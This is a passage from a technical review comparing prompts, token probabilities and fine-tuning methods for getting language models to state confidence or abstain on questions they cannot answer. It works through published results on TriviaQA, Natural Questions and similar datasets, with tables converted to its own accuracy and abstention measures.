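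Weighting by confidence, the paper's preferred method for detecting errors, had the highest AUROC on five of the six sets. But its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.41, worse than chance, which lowered its average to 0.669, the same as that of simple agreement.

### Written certainty against token probability

An operator with access to the probabilities a model assigns to its answer's tokens could threshold those instead of the model's stated confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, compared the two. Their prompt asked for a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". For the token probabilities, they averaged the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and used 20% of the questions to choose a threshold.

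They conclude that token probability is generally more accurate, because its alignment with correctness was higher. The table converts their figures to K, U and S. Besides Natural Questions, it includes questions that ask for a celebrity's mother or father ("Parent") and questions that ask for a child of that usually less famous parent ("Child").

| Model and questions | Written word, K / U / S | Token probability, K / U / S |
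|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B), Natural Questions | 94 / 24 / 59 | 24 / 93 / 59 |
| Mistral (7B), Natural Questions | 74 / 58 / 66 | 19 / 94 / 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Natural Questions | 91 / 25 / 58 | 46 / 79 / 62 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 87 / 27 / 57 | 53 / 78 / 65 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Parent | 75 / 51 / 63 | 93 / 38 / 66 |
| ChatGPT, Parent | 84 / 32 / 58 | 83 / 68 / 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, Child | 90 / 69 / 80 | 49 / 93 / 71 |
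| ChatGPT, Child | 94 / 64 / 79 | 30 / 97 / 64 |

On this measure, token probability is better in four rows, equal in one and worse in three. The paper reports that token probability's lead grew on the rarer Child questions, but the written word is well ahead there on S. ChatGPT got 86.8% of the Child questions wrong, so always abstaining would have given an alignment of 86.8%, almost as high as token probability's 88.2%.

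The cause is probably the threshold, which Ni and colleagues chose to maximise alignment. When a model gets most questions wrong, that choice favours abstaining on nearly everything. A threshold chosen for S might have made token probability look better. They also measured how strongly each signal correlated with correctness, without using a threshold, and the correlation was generally higher for token probability.

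The models' written confidence agreed only loosely with their token probabilities, with a rank correlation between 0.22 and 0.37 on Natural Questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found an even weaker connection in seven small models. Token probability explained a median of 6% of the variation in their stated percentages, though those percentages varied very little.

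Newer comparisons, such as the test of Qwen3-8B described earlier, also tend to favour computed signals. But many providers don't provide token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models, and the necessary probabilities were unavailable for two of them.

### How closely the numbers cluster

Cacioli asked the seven models 524 TriviaQA questions and told them to follow each answer with a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the readable replies were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a number below 50. The AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and most of the separation between right and wrong answers came from the small minority of replies below 95. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, so he could not have picked the cut-off of 95 to suit the results.

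Cacioli classed all seven signals as invalid, but his test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It treats every confidence of 0.5 or more as high and rejects a signal if nearly all the replies, or nearly all the wrong answers, are rated high. This shows only that a threshold of 0.5 is useless. P(True) from the maths-trained Qwen3-8B would have failed the same test, even though it ranked the model's AIME answers well. Cacioli's broader argument still holds when a model gives the same number to a right answer and a wrong one, because no rescaling can separate them.

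Larger and newer models also tend to state the same few confidence values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available integers. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right.

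Clustered confidence values can still rank answers usefully. GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.88 in this study, the highest of the six models. Gemini's figures are harder to reconcile. It answered 78% of all questions correctly. In a single pool of 100 such questions, 14 of the 22 wrong answers would have had the top confidence value of 100, as would most of the right ones, so the AUROC could be no higher than 0.57. The paper reports 0.79. The figures are averages over three question sets, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

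### Other scales, phrases, guesses and reasoning

Dai and Wang also varied the scale. They measured separation with meta-d′, which they define as

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).

H is the share of right answers whose confidence is above a fixed cut-off, and F is the share of wrong answers whose confidence is above it, so H equals K and F equals 1 − U. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve.

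A scale of 0 to 20 gave the highest meta-d′ for all seven models in this part of the study, but the gains over the usual scale of 0 to 100 were small. For GPT-5.2, meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92. If K and U were equal, that would correspond to S rising from 82% to 83%. The largest gain in S, for the smaller Qwen3 model, would be about two points. A scale of 0 to 5 was worse than 0 to 100 for every model.

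Starting the scale at 60 instead of 0 lowered GPT-5.2's meta-d′ to 1.38, equivalent to an S of about 75%. The models didn't spread their replies over the new range. Part of the drop may come from the measurement, because the study rescales every reply to between 0 and 1 and uses cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. On a scale of 60 to 100, a reply of 95 becomes 0.875 and no longer counts as high confidence.

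The models also kept giving round numbers when the scale had unusual endpoints. On a scale from 3 to 38, at least 58% of each model's replies were multiples of five, and up to 21% fell clearly outside the range.

Tian and colleagues tested several other changes on the same SciQ questions, which makes their effects easy to compare.

| Prompt | ChatGPT, ECE | ChatGPT, AUC | GPT-4, ECE | GPT-4, AUC |
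|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guess and a probability | 0.234 | 0.744 | 0.201 | 0.843 |
| Probability in a second call | 0.340 | 0.677 | – | – |
| Reasoning, then probability in a second call | 0.323 | 0.683 | – | – |
| Phrase, with values from a survey of people | 0.166 | 0.703 | 0.148 | 0.835 |
| Phrase, with values from graded answers | 0.064 | 0.674 | 0.028 | 0.828 |
| Two guesses | 0.132 | 0.766 | 0.140 | 0.813 |
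| Four guesses | 0.065 | 0.763 | 0.056 | 0.815 |

The two rows for phrases show the effect of rescaling. Replacing the survey's value for each phrase, such as "Likely", with the share of answers given that phrase that were right greatly improved calibration. AUC fell slightly, perhaps because the new values changed the order of some phrases or brought them closer together. Both versions ranked answers a little less well than probabilities did.

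Asking for confidence in phrases instead of percentages can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cacioli gave his small models ten confidence categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and told them not to explain. Five models that had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly with percentages answered no more than 4.2% correctly with the categories. Tian's larger models didn't have this problem. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) similarly found that the smallest models did better with simple prompts and large ones with more complex prompts.

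When asked for several guesses, the model lists possible answers with a probability for each, and the system uses the most probable one. Going from one guess to four cut ECE by more than 70% for both models, but AUC rose by only 0.02 for ChatGPT and fell by 0.03 for GPT-4. A system that picks its threshold on graded questions would therefore gain little from the extra guesses. Xiong and colleagues found a larger gain with GPT-3.5, where asking for several guesses instead of one raised the average AUROC over five question sets from 0.56 to 0.65.

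In a later version of the idea, the model rates each alternative separately. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports that on TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B often gave a high P(True) to alternatives that contradicted its own answer, so its confidence in that answer alone would have been misleading.

Reasoning before stating the number made little difference in Tian's test (second and third rows of the table). In Xiong and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5, it lowered average ECE over five datasets from 0.41 to 0.25 but left AUROC at 0.56. Reasoning raised accuracy while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%, so the gap between the two shrank, but the model got no better at spotting its errors.

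Models trained to reason at length may be different. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that their calibration improves as they reason. Showing ordinary models three worked examples of such reasoning also improved their scores on all three measures and both datasets in that test.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves the numbers bunched

Training might spread the numbers out if prompts can't. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues examined the open reasoning models Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. They sampled ten replies to each training problem. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also had high confidence.

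Reinforcement learning has the model generate replies, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. One existing method uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 scores about −0.90, and the same answer with 0.30 scores −0.09. The reward clearly favours lower confidence in wrong answers, but the model can learn this only from replies it generates.

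In the paper's analysis, the training signal that makes a value c_i more or less probable is π_i(u_i − J), where π_i is the probability that the model states c_i, u_i is the expected reward for that value, and J is the average reward over all values. The signal is therefore weak for values that the model rarely states.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and states 0.95 in 99% of its replies and 0.30 in the other 1%. The better value, 0.30, gets a signal of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.65², or about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the signal would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. The calculation treats the values as separate options, but a real network shares parameters between them, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

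When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few confidence values. To fix this, they added a round of fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training problem 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is the average of its own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the 50 answers that were right. If 35 of the 50 were right, the target is 0.85 for the right answers and 0.35 for the wrong ones, which keeps the average target at 0.70.

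Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, the team sampled the same number of replies for each target value. The model learned to state the target from both right and wrong answers, but it learned reasoning only from right ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on eight maths datasets and eight others, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA.

| Training | Maths, ECE | Maths, AUROC | Other, ECE | Other, AUROC |
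|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised AUROC on these test sets, so the bunching seems to slow improvement without preventing it. Running CalibSFT before reinforcement learning helped with all five methods tested, but AUROC rose by only 0.01 to 0.05 on the non-maths questions. CalibSFT alone worsened the ranking on those questions but almost halved ECE, so most of the benefit on unfamiliar questions was in calibration.

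The same study trained models to use different scales. With reinforcement learning alone, AUROC on maths was 0.736 for the words low, medium and high, 0.790 for integers from 0 to 9, and 0.818 for probabilities. Finer scales did help after training, but moving from integers to probabilities raised AUROC only about half as much as moving from words to integers.

### Moving a threshold to other questions

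A threshold chosen on one dataset can fail on another even if K and U stay the same, because the model may know fewer of the answers. In the invented example, a threshold of 1.0 gains 4 points at L = 1, but it would lose 9 points if the model knew the answers to only 10 of the next 100 questions.

The same confidence number can also mean different things on different datasets. After reinforcement learning, Wang's Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 was therefore less likely to be correct on MinervaMath, and a threshold chosen on MATH-500 would let through too many errors there. The GPT-3 model trained by Lin and colleagues was instead underconfident on easier problems.

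Other evidence comes from computed scores. Ni and colleagues found that the best threshold for token probability varied considerably across three datasets, Natural Questions, Parent and Child. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted corrections on one maths dataset and applied them to another. One correction, based on token probabilities, gave worse calibration on the new dataset than the uncorrected probabilities did.

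*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested thresholds meant to keep the error rate below a set limit. With a threshold chosen on MMLU, one model answered 28.8% of the questions in ARC, a set of science questions, and two other models answered none. The first model answered 69.5% when the threshold was chosen on ARC itself. A threshold chosen on Natural Questions also left every TriviaQA question unanswered, even when the team added graded TriviaQA questions to help set it. That result may be due as much to how hard the limit was to meet as to the move between datasets.

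Thresholds sometimes carry over better. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) chose them on LongFact and applied them to FactScore, which also tests the facts in longer texts. Error rates stayed broadly close to their targets, though the trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping content was worse than on LongFact. An operator who applies a threshold to a new kind of question therefore needs some graded examples of that kind, at least to check that the old value still works.

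## Which prompt does best on the same questions?

*Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* compares all four prompts on the same models and questions. Studies that use different models and questions can't show which prompt works best. The prompt results are identical in the June 2024 preprint and the August 2025 workshop paper. The models, two chat versions of Llama 2, date from 2023 and are far smaller than current systems, so the scores don't show how well a current model would do.

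### Four prompts on two Llama 2 models

Each model answered 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. A question counted as known if the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer. Each cell gives K, U and S in percent.

| Model and questions | Prior | Posterior | In-context IDK | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TriviaQA | 96.3 / 7.5 / 51.9 | 70.5 / 57.9 / 64.2 | 86.4 / 25.8 / 56.1 | 14.3 / 95.8 / 55.1 |
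| 7B, Natural Questions | 97.0 / 10.3 / 53.6 | 62.7 / 55.6 / 59.1 | 53.6 / 65.1 / 59.3 | 17.5 / 95.0 / 56.3 |
| 7B, PopQA | 65.4 / 31.8 / 48.6 | 31.6 / 82.8 / 57.2 | 42.3 / 85.3 / 63.8 | 17.6 / 97.3 / 57.4 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | 88.6 / 14.2 / 51.4 | 100 / 0.3 / 50.0 | 99.7 / 1.5 / 50.6 | 60.0 / 68.9 / 64.4 |
| 13B, Natural Questions | 81.3 / 26.5 / 53.9 | 100 / 0.0 / 50.0 | 96.8 / 6.7 / 51.7 | 44.7 / 89.8 / 67.3 |
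| 13B, PopQA | 38.2 / 81.8 / 60.0 | 100 / 0.1 / 50.0 | 90.8 / 25.1 / 58.0 | 50.8 / 81.8 / 66.3 |

For the smaller model, the posterior prompt did best on TriviaQA and worked examples did best on PopQA. On Natural Questions, the gap between the two was within what chance could produce, since chance can move S by two or three points with this many questions. For the larger model, verbalized confidence did best on all three sets, and the posterior prompt was useless because the model replied "Sure" to almost everything.

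Some of the other results are almost as extreme. With the confidence prompt, the smaller model kept only 14.3% of the TriviaQA answers it knew. With the prior prompt, the larger model failed to reject most of its wrong answers on TriviaQA. On PopQA, the same prompt caught 81.8% of wrong answers but also rejected more than three fifths of the questions the model knew. The wording was the same for both datasets, so something about the questions, perhaps how obscure their subjects were, must have changed how readily the model replied No.

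The larger model could answer more questions in every set, but it was no better overall at indicating which ones it could answer. Averaged over the four prompts and three sets, S was 57% for the smaller model and 56% for the larger.

These scores depend on one main wording for each method. The team also used three more prior and four more posterior wordings to check whether a model's replies agreed across prompts. For the smaller model on TriviaQA, replies to randomly chosen prior and posterior wordings agreed on only 35.2% of the questions. Replies to the main wordings must have agreed more often, because the table implies that the model replied Yes to about 94% of the questions and Sure to about 55%, so both replies were positive on at least 49%. Unless the team counted unreadable replies as disagreements, the other wordings must have produced quite different decisions, and testing with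 them might have ranked the methods differently.

### The best prompt depends on the penalty

The earlier formula, aK − L(1 − a)(1 − U), ranks the prompts for any penalty L on a wrong answer. For the smaller Llama 2, 904 of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions counted as known, so a is 0.452. The prior prompt therefore scores 0.452 × 0.963 − L × 0.548 × 0.925, or 0.435 − 0.507L.

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers prevented per right answer lost | Score per question |
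|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 904 | 1,096 | – | 0.452 − 0.548L |
| Prior | 871 | 1,014 | 2.5 | 0.435 − 0.507L |
| In-context IDK | 781 | 813 | 2.3 | 0.391 − 0.407L |
| Posterior | 637 | 461 | 2.4 | 0.319 − 0.231L |
| Verbalized confidence | 129 | 46 | 1.4 | 0.065 − 0.023L |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

The prior, in-context and posterior prompts lost almost the same number of correct answers for each wrong answer they prevented. They differed mainly in how many wrong answers they prevented. The confidence prompt lost more correct answers per wrong answer prevented, and its ratio was close to that of abstaining on every question.

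One policy overtakes another at the penalty L where their scores are equal. Always answering ties with the posterior prompt when 0.452 − 0.548L = 0.319 − 0.231L, so L = 0.133/0.317, or about 0.42. The posterior prompt ties with verbalized confidence at L = 0.254/0.208, or about 1.2, and the score for verbalized confidence falls to zero at about 2.8. Always answering is therefore best for penalties below about 0.4, the posterior prompt from there to 1.2, verbalized confidence from 1.2 to 2.8, and always abstaining above that. The prior prompt is best only between 0.41 and 0.42, by a negligible margin, and in-context IDK is never best.

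This calculation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the model's underlying answers. That is reasonable for the prior and posterior prompts, which only determine whether the user sees the plain answer. The "I don't know" and confidence prompts make the model answer again, and it may have answered wrongly, rather than abstained, on some of the known questions they lost. If that happened on 50 of the 775 known questions that the confidence prompt lost, its wrong answers would rise from 46 to 96 and its score would reach zero at a penalty of about 1.3, not 2.8. New right answers to unknown questions would have the opposite effect.

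For the larger model on TriviaQA, in-context IDK and the posterior prompt are practically the same as always answering, which is the best policy up to a penalty of about 0.6. Verbalized confidence is best from there to about 2.1, and always abstaining is best above that. On Natural Questions, the smaller model could answer only 16.6% of the questions correctly, so at a penalty of 1 all four of its prompts score below a system that never answers.

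### Token probabilities and training on the same questions

The same paper tests methods that need more access to the model. The first row below shows the result for the best prompt in each column. This overstates how well prompting would work in practice, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which prompt would be best. All figures are S, in percent.

| Method | 7B, TriviaQA | 7B, Natural Questions | 7B, PopQA | 13B, TriviaQA | 13B, Natural Questions | 13B, PopQA |
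|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four prompts | 64.2 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| First token's probability | 72.2 | 65.3 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 60.7 | 69.2 |
| Lowest token probability | 74.0 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 68.1 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| Product of probabilities | 74.8 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuning on "unknown" labels | 79.4 | 66.6 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 69.3 | 73.6 |
| CoKE | 75.0 | 70.1 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 69.2 | 76.4 |

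The three token-probability methods set a threshold on the probability of the answer's first token, the probability of its least likely token, or the product of all its token probabilities, adjusted for length. Chen and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize S on 100 graded TriviaQA questions. For the smaller model, all three methods beat every prompt on all three datasets. For the larger model, verbalized confidence matched the best of these methods on Natural Questions and beat the other two methods on that dataset.

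A threshold based on 100 questions may not be very stable. In the June 2024 preprint, the product method gave the larger model a K of 90.6% and a U of 50.9% on TriviaQA. In the workshop version, K was 65.8% and U was 80.9%, while S rose only from 70.7% to 73.3%. A different threshold would explain most of that change.

The paper also shows that the posterior prompt's verdicts barely tracked these probabilities. For the smaller model's correct answers on TriviaQA, the least likely token had an average probability of 0.86 when the verdict was "Sure" and 0.85 when it was "Unsure". For wrong answers, the averages were 0.63 for "Sure" and 0.55 for "Unsure". The verdicts still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so they probably reflect other information, and a system that used both signals might do better than one that used either alone.

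Fine-tuning updates a model's parameters by training it on chosen examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA questions and their correct answers did not improve abstention, leaving S between 46% and 52%. In a second version, the team first had the model answer the training questions, then replaced the target with "Unknow" wherever it was wrong. This gave the best results on TriviaQA, with S at 79.4% and 82.0% for the two models. On Natural Questions, S was about 13 points lower for both, which suggests that part of what they learned was specific to TriviaQA.

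The team's method, CoKE (Confidence-derived Knowledge boundary Expression), trains the model without graded answers. The model answers TriviaQA's training questions, and the team ranks the questions by the probability of the least likely token in each answer. They treat the top 20% as known and the bottom 10% as unknown, and discard the uncertain ones in between, which leaves about 23,000 questions. Each question is then put to the model in three forms, as a prior prompt, a plain request for the answer, and a posterior prompt. The targets, in that order, are "Yes", the model's own answer and "Sure" for a known question, and "No", "Unknow" and "Unsure" for an unknown one.

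Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) + Σ ‖P(yᵢ | xᵢ) − P(yⱼ | xⱼ)‖².

Here xᵢ is one of the three prompts and yᵢ is its target reply. The first part makes each target more probable. The second penalizes the model when the targets for any two prompts differ in probability, so that it doesn't reply Yes beforehand and Unsure afterwards. The training adjusts only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. It doesn't change the layers that earlier research links to stored facts, because the aim is to change only what the model reports about its knowledge.

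On TriviaQA, CoKE scored below fine-tuning on graded answers, by 4 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. On the other two sets, it scored 3 to 4 points higher in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. The paper calls this a significant advantage in generalization, which seems too strong given the tie. The penalty for inconsistency raised S by only 1 to 2 points on the new question sets, but it raised agreement between differently worded prompts from 46.3% to 92.1% of TriviaQA questions.

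The paper breaks down CoKE's results in detail for the smaller model on TriviaQA. After training, the model gave wrong answers to 1.6% of the questions it had known before and right answers to 3.7% of those it hadn't. At a penalty of 1, it scores 0.21 per question, compared with 0.09 for the posterior prompt, 0.20 for a threshold on the lowest token probability and 0.24 for fine-tuning on graded answers.

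### An earlier comparison with ChatGPT

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adapted eleven existing methods for deciding when to abstain and tested them on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT. The tasks were MMLU, K-Crosswords (puzzles built from linked facts), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and propaganda detection.

Three of the methods closely match ones described here: a threshold on token probability, a threshold on stated confidence, and a posterior prompt that offers True and False. A fourth asks whether the model needs more information to answer, which is similar to the prior prompt. Feng and colleagues report accuracy on the answered questions, the margin of right answers over wrong ones, and the share of correct decisions. Together, these determine K and U. The table shows ChatGPT's results converted to K, U and S.

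| Task | Token probability | Stated confidence | True or False? | More information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 / 41 / 63 | 99 / 0 / 50 | 71 / 44 / 57 | 57 / 48 / 53 |
| K-Crosswords | 93 / 7 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 50 | 55 / 77 / 66 | 71 / 33 / 52 |
| HellaSwag | 61 / 57 / 59 | 100 / 0 / 50 | 83 / 44 / 63 | 64 / 36 / 50 |
| Propaganda | 4 / 95 / 50 | 15 / 87 / 51 | 15 / 92 / 54 | 94 / 18 / 56 |

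Stated confidence did badly, though it came first with the larger Llama 2. The way the team chose thresholds may explain much of this. They minimized wrong decisions on a separate set of graded questions. As with Ni and colleagues' thresholds, this favours an extreme when the confidence numbers rank answers poorly. On MMLU, where ChatGPT was right 70% of the time, it favours answering everything. On propaganda, where ChatGPT was right only about 40% of the time, it favours always abstaining. Chen and colleagues chose thresholds to maximize S, which doesn't reward either extreme.

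The True-or-False prompt needs no threshold, and it had a higher S than token probability on every task except MMLU. This is an exception to the pattern in Llama 2. An operator who uses token probabilities with a badly chosen threshold can do worse than one who asks the model directly.

ChatGPT also improved after being fine-tuned to abstain on questions it had answered incorrectly. S reached about 70% on MMLU, 72% on HellaSwag and 59% on propaganda, higher than with any of the four methods in the table.

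The paper's own proposal uses several models. In the cooperative version, they write feedback on an answer, and a judge model decides whether to keep the answer. In one variant, a single model plays several experts. In the competitive version, other models supply passages that support alternative answers, and the system abstains if the original model changes its answer most of the time. For ChatGPT on MMLU, the single-model cooperative variant had a K of 76% and a U of 65%, while the competitive version had 46% and 94%. Both had an S of 70%, about the same as fine-tuning, but they require many more calls per question.

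### Newer models, with the same prompts and similar ones

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts against several kinds of training on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. One prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know". The other was a posterior prompt with the replies "sure" and "unsure".

Their main score, unlike S, is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for abstaining on unknown ones. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A model that always answers or always abstains gets zero, so this score penalizes these extremes much more than S does. The trained models learned only from TriviaQA questions. SimpleQA, the last column, consists of short questions written to be hard for GPT-4.

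| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, permission | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3, sure or unsure | 55.0 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3, permission | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3, sure or unsure | 51.3 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 20.6 |
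| Qwen3, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

The permission prompt beat the posterior prompt in five of the eight comparisons, but neither was dependable. Llama 3's score with the permission prompt fell from 58.7 on Natural Questions to 10.4 on SciQ, where it hardly ever abstained on questions it got wrong.

R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on "I don't know" labels, much like the fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues tested. It beat the better prompt on TriviaQA by 12 points for Qwen3 and 19 for Llama 3. On the other datasets, its only large lead was for Llama 3 on SciQ. On Natural Questions, adding a sentence that permitted the model to say "I don't know" did as well as R-Tuning for Llama 3 and slightly better for Qwen3.

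An and colleagues propose GeoDe (Geometric Denoising), which tries to remove training questions mislabelled because of lucky guesses or formatting errors. They trained a probe on the model's hidden states and kept only the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary between the probe's two predictions. CoKE similarly discards answers of middling probability. GeoDe beat R-Tuning for both models on all four sets, by about 3 to 5 points for Llama 3 on the first three sets, and by 0.5 to 2.9 points for Qwen3.

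In *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (February 2026), Sheng, Wang and colleagues used almost the same prior prompt on three other models, Qwen2-7B and the commercial models Qwen-flash and Doubao-flash. The questions came from Chinese medical and finance exams. Their posterior prompt asks for "Confident" or "Unconfident", and their confidence prompt asks for a confidence level without naming a scale.

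For the prior and posterior prompts, the paper's average recall appears to be the same measure as S, because giving the same reply every time scores 50% with two classes. Average recall ranged from 48% to 53% across all three models and both subjects, so the replies carried almost no information about what the models knew. Qwen-flash's posterior verdicts were correct on 10.6% of the medical questions and 80.1% of the finance questions, which fits a model that was unconfident about nearly every medical answer and confident about nearly every finance answer.

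The confidence prompt, by contrast, seems to have called every finance question unknown for Qwen-flash. The paper sorts questions into known, partly known and unknown, and it labels 9.9% of the finance questions as unknown to that model. The prompt's accuracy on them was also 9.9%, and its average recall was one third, which are the scores it would get by calling every question unknown. On the medical questions, it seems to have called nearly every one known. The team used training questions to choose the cut-offs that turn confidence into classes, and those cut-offs may partly explain the results.

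Thresholds on token probability did much better, with an average recall of 50% to 67%, compared with 33% for a constant reply. But they had an advantage because the labels were also based on token probability. Sheng and colleagues took the token probability p of each answer, replaced it with 1 − p if the answer was wrong, and grouped the results by accuracy. An answer with p = 0.6 ends up at 0.6 or 0.4, and both can fall in the "partly known" class, so much of the label can be predicted from token probability alone. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the prompts failed than that token probability works.

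The team's own method trains a small separate network to predict that adjusted probability from the question, the answer and the token probability. Its average recall was 67% to 71%, but the method benefits from the same labels.

### Prompting and training on unanswerable questions

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) compares worked examples with training on questions that have no reliable answer. One of its maths questions asks for x² + y but never defines y. Such gaps are in the question rather than the model's knowledge, so these results bear only indirectly on the earlier comparisons.

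Every prompt in the test told the model to reply "I don't know" and explain why if it found a question unanswerable. The in-context version added examples of four answerable questions and one unanswerable question, the mix that had worked best in a pilot test. The last column is 50% plus half the difference between the two abstention rates, which makes it comparable to S.

| Qwen2.5 model and method | Right on answerable | Abstains on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Balance |
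|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, default | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 45% |
| 3B, examples | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 68% |
| 3B, fine-tuning | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 67% |
| 3B, fine-tuning on more data | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 77% |
| 3B, Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 74% |
| 7B, default | 62.4% | 12.7% | 47.2% | 67% |
| 7B, examples | 58.8% | 12.5% | 45.9% | 67% |
| 32B, default | 71.9% | 11.5% | 56.9% | 73% |
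| 32B, examples | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 76% |

Without examples, the smallest model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. Five examples reversed this and improved its balance about as much as the first round of fine-tuning did, although fine-tuning also made it answer more questions correctly. Examples hardly changed the 7-billion-parameter model's abstentions, but they raised the share of unanswerable questions for which it correctly explained what was missing from 2.3% to 36.7%.

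Abstain-R1 starts from the fine-tuned model and adds reinforcement learning. On an answerable question, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, abstaining gets a reward of 0.3, and correctly explaining the problem adds another 0.7. The resulting model has the best accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter versions. But the second round of fine-tuning separated answerable from unanswerable questions better, and so did the 32-billion-parameter model with only examples in its prompt.

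The team also varied the penalty for abstaining on an answerable question. With no penalty, the model abstained on 36.2% of the answerable questions and 82.4% of the unanswerable ones. With a penalty of 1, the rates were 20.4% and 68.1%. The balance was 73% without the penalty and 74% with it, so the penalty made the model abstain less often but barely changed how well it told the two kinds of question apart.

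Part of the advantage of training may exist because Liang and colleagues built the fine-tuning data and most of the test from the same collections. The gain was smaller on world knowledge, the part of the test closest to trivia. There, training raised abstention from 20.5% to 58.5% on unanswerable questions, but also from 21.5% to 39.0% on answerable ones, and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 37.0%.

### Where the rankings agree

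Training a model on its own graded errors worked better than prompting when the test questions resembled the training questions. This held for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 on TriviaQA and for ChatGPT on MMLU. The advantage usually shrank on other questions. On Natural Questions, the newer models did about as well with a sentence in the prompt allowing them to say "I don't know" as with R-Tuning.

The Yes-or-No prior prompt did poorly in both studies that used it. S stayed below 54% for all five models, except that the larger Llama 2 reached 60% on PopQA.

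The ranking of the other prompts varies by model. Verbalized confidence was best for the larger Llama 2 and close to useless for ChatGPT and Qwen-flash. The posterior prompt helped with ChatGPT and the smaller Llama 2, but not the larger one. Worked examples improved abstention for GPT-3, in tests by Cohen and colleagues, and for the smallest Qwen2.5, but not for the 7-billion-parameter version. Because even two sizes of the same model can need different prompts, an operator would have to test the prompts on graded questions with the model in use.

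## Why do some prompts make a model always answer or always abstain?

On TriviaQA, the larger Llama 2 replied "Sure" about almost every answer it had given, right or wrong. The smaller one, when asked for a confidence number, abstained on 86% of the questions it knew. Two faults can produce such results. The model's confidence may separate known from unknown questions fairly well while the threshold is much too high or too low, so moving the threshold helps. Or the reply may carry no information about what the model knows, so no threshold helps. In both cases, S can be close to 50%.

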